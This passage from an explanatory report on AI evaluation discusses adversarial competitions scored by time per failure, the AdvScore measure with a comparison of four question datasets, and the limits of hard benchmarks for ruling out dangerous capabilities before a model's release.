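To measure a trend, the insurer would repeat the second step at regular intervals, with the same kind of claims and the same marking. It would also need to repeat the first step occasionally, because a new model may fail in ways that the old list doesn't cover.

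### Measuring how hard failures are to find

Bowman and Dahl oppose using one model's failures to test others, but they see a use for what they call adversarial competitions. In these, organisers compare several systems by how hard it is to collect valid items that each one fails. They suggest holding them periodically, alongside more frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark.

Suppose the same team spends 100 hours trying to break each of two models and finds 50 valid failures of model A and 10 of model B. The average time per failure, which serves as the score, is 2 hours for A and 10 hours for B. Since the team searched for each model's failures separately, neither model's score depends on how many mistakes it shares with the other. The score also has no fixed maximum, although finding any failures might eventually take too long.

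The records from building some older benchmarks contain similar information, such as how often AdversarialQA's writers fooled each filtering model.

For a competition to be fair, each writer should face the models in a random order, because writers improve with practice. Organisers should also decide in advance whether 50 variations on one mistake count as 50 failures or one. Even then, the result wouldn't measure how often the failures happen in ordinary use, because a failure that takes an expert ten hours to find could come up every day in somebody's job.

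Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam with a three-week hackathon, offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The hackathon could also serve as an adversarial competition if the organisers recorded unsuccessful attempts to find such tasks for each model, since the winning tasks alone can't show how hard they were to find.

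Another measure tracks whether a benchmark still exposes a weakness relative to people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, define a question's AdvScore as

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

Here $\mu$ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's chance, both estimated with item response theory. The term $\delta$ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of success, and a large difference may mean the question is ambiguous. The term $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If people have an 80% chance and models a 50% chance, with $\delta$ = 0.2 and $\kappa$ = 0.5, the AdvScore is 0.3 ÷ 1.2 × 1.5, or about 0.38.

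A benchmark's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and a negative score means that models do better than people. Sung and colleagues compared four datasets:

| Dataset | Kind of question | $\mu$ | $\delta$ | $\kappa$ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Written to be hard for models but not people | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Written to fool models | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
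| FM2 | Fact-checking | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge in two steps | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

TrickMe scored highest against the models of 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have scored below zero since 2022. The study included models only up to the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the two positive scores have probably fallen since.

AdvQA's first place is weak evidence that it is the best of the four, because Sung and colleagues built it themselves and used AdvScore to reward its writers. The penalty for ambiguity is also small. By definition, $\delta$ can't exceed 0.5, so a question keeps at least two thirds of its margin however much the experts differ.

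The approach is still useful for deciding when to stop citing a benchmark as evidence that people outperform AI, but it requires far more human answers than most designers collect. AdvQA has 1,839 responses from 172 people, while SimpleBench had only nine participants.

### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

AI companies also use hard tests to argue that a model is safe to release. If a dangerous task requires certain skills, and the model fails a good test of those skills, it probably can't do the task.

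A test built from questions a model got wrong can't show that the model is incapable of dangerous work, because the model would score zero on it however capable it was. The questions have to be hard for the same reasons the dangerous work is hard, and they should be no harder than that work, or a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

Testers also have to get the best performance they can out of the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with other settings. In a safety test, underestimating a model's ability by that much would falsely reassure testers.

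When a model gets nearly everything right, the test no longer shows the limits of its ability, so it can't rule out that the model is dangerous. The high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, since the real task may require much more than the test does. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A model reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months.

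In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests for automating AI research that the company could no longer use them to rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who judged that the model couldn't fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Outsiders have less reason to trust a survey of a developer's own staff than a test they could run themselves.

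Harder replacement tests cost more and take longer to build. Just timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Studies that compare people working with and without AI can measure a danger more directly, but they can take months, and companies may release stronger models in the meantime.

Forecasts can help developers plan when to start building a replacement test. Suppose a test can rule out a capability only while the best score is below 50%. If the best model now scores 20% and the odds of success multiply by 8.5 a year, as they did on Cybench in 2025, the test will stop being useful in about eight months. If a replacement takes a year to build, work on it should have started four months ago.
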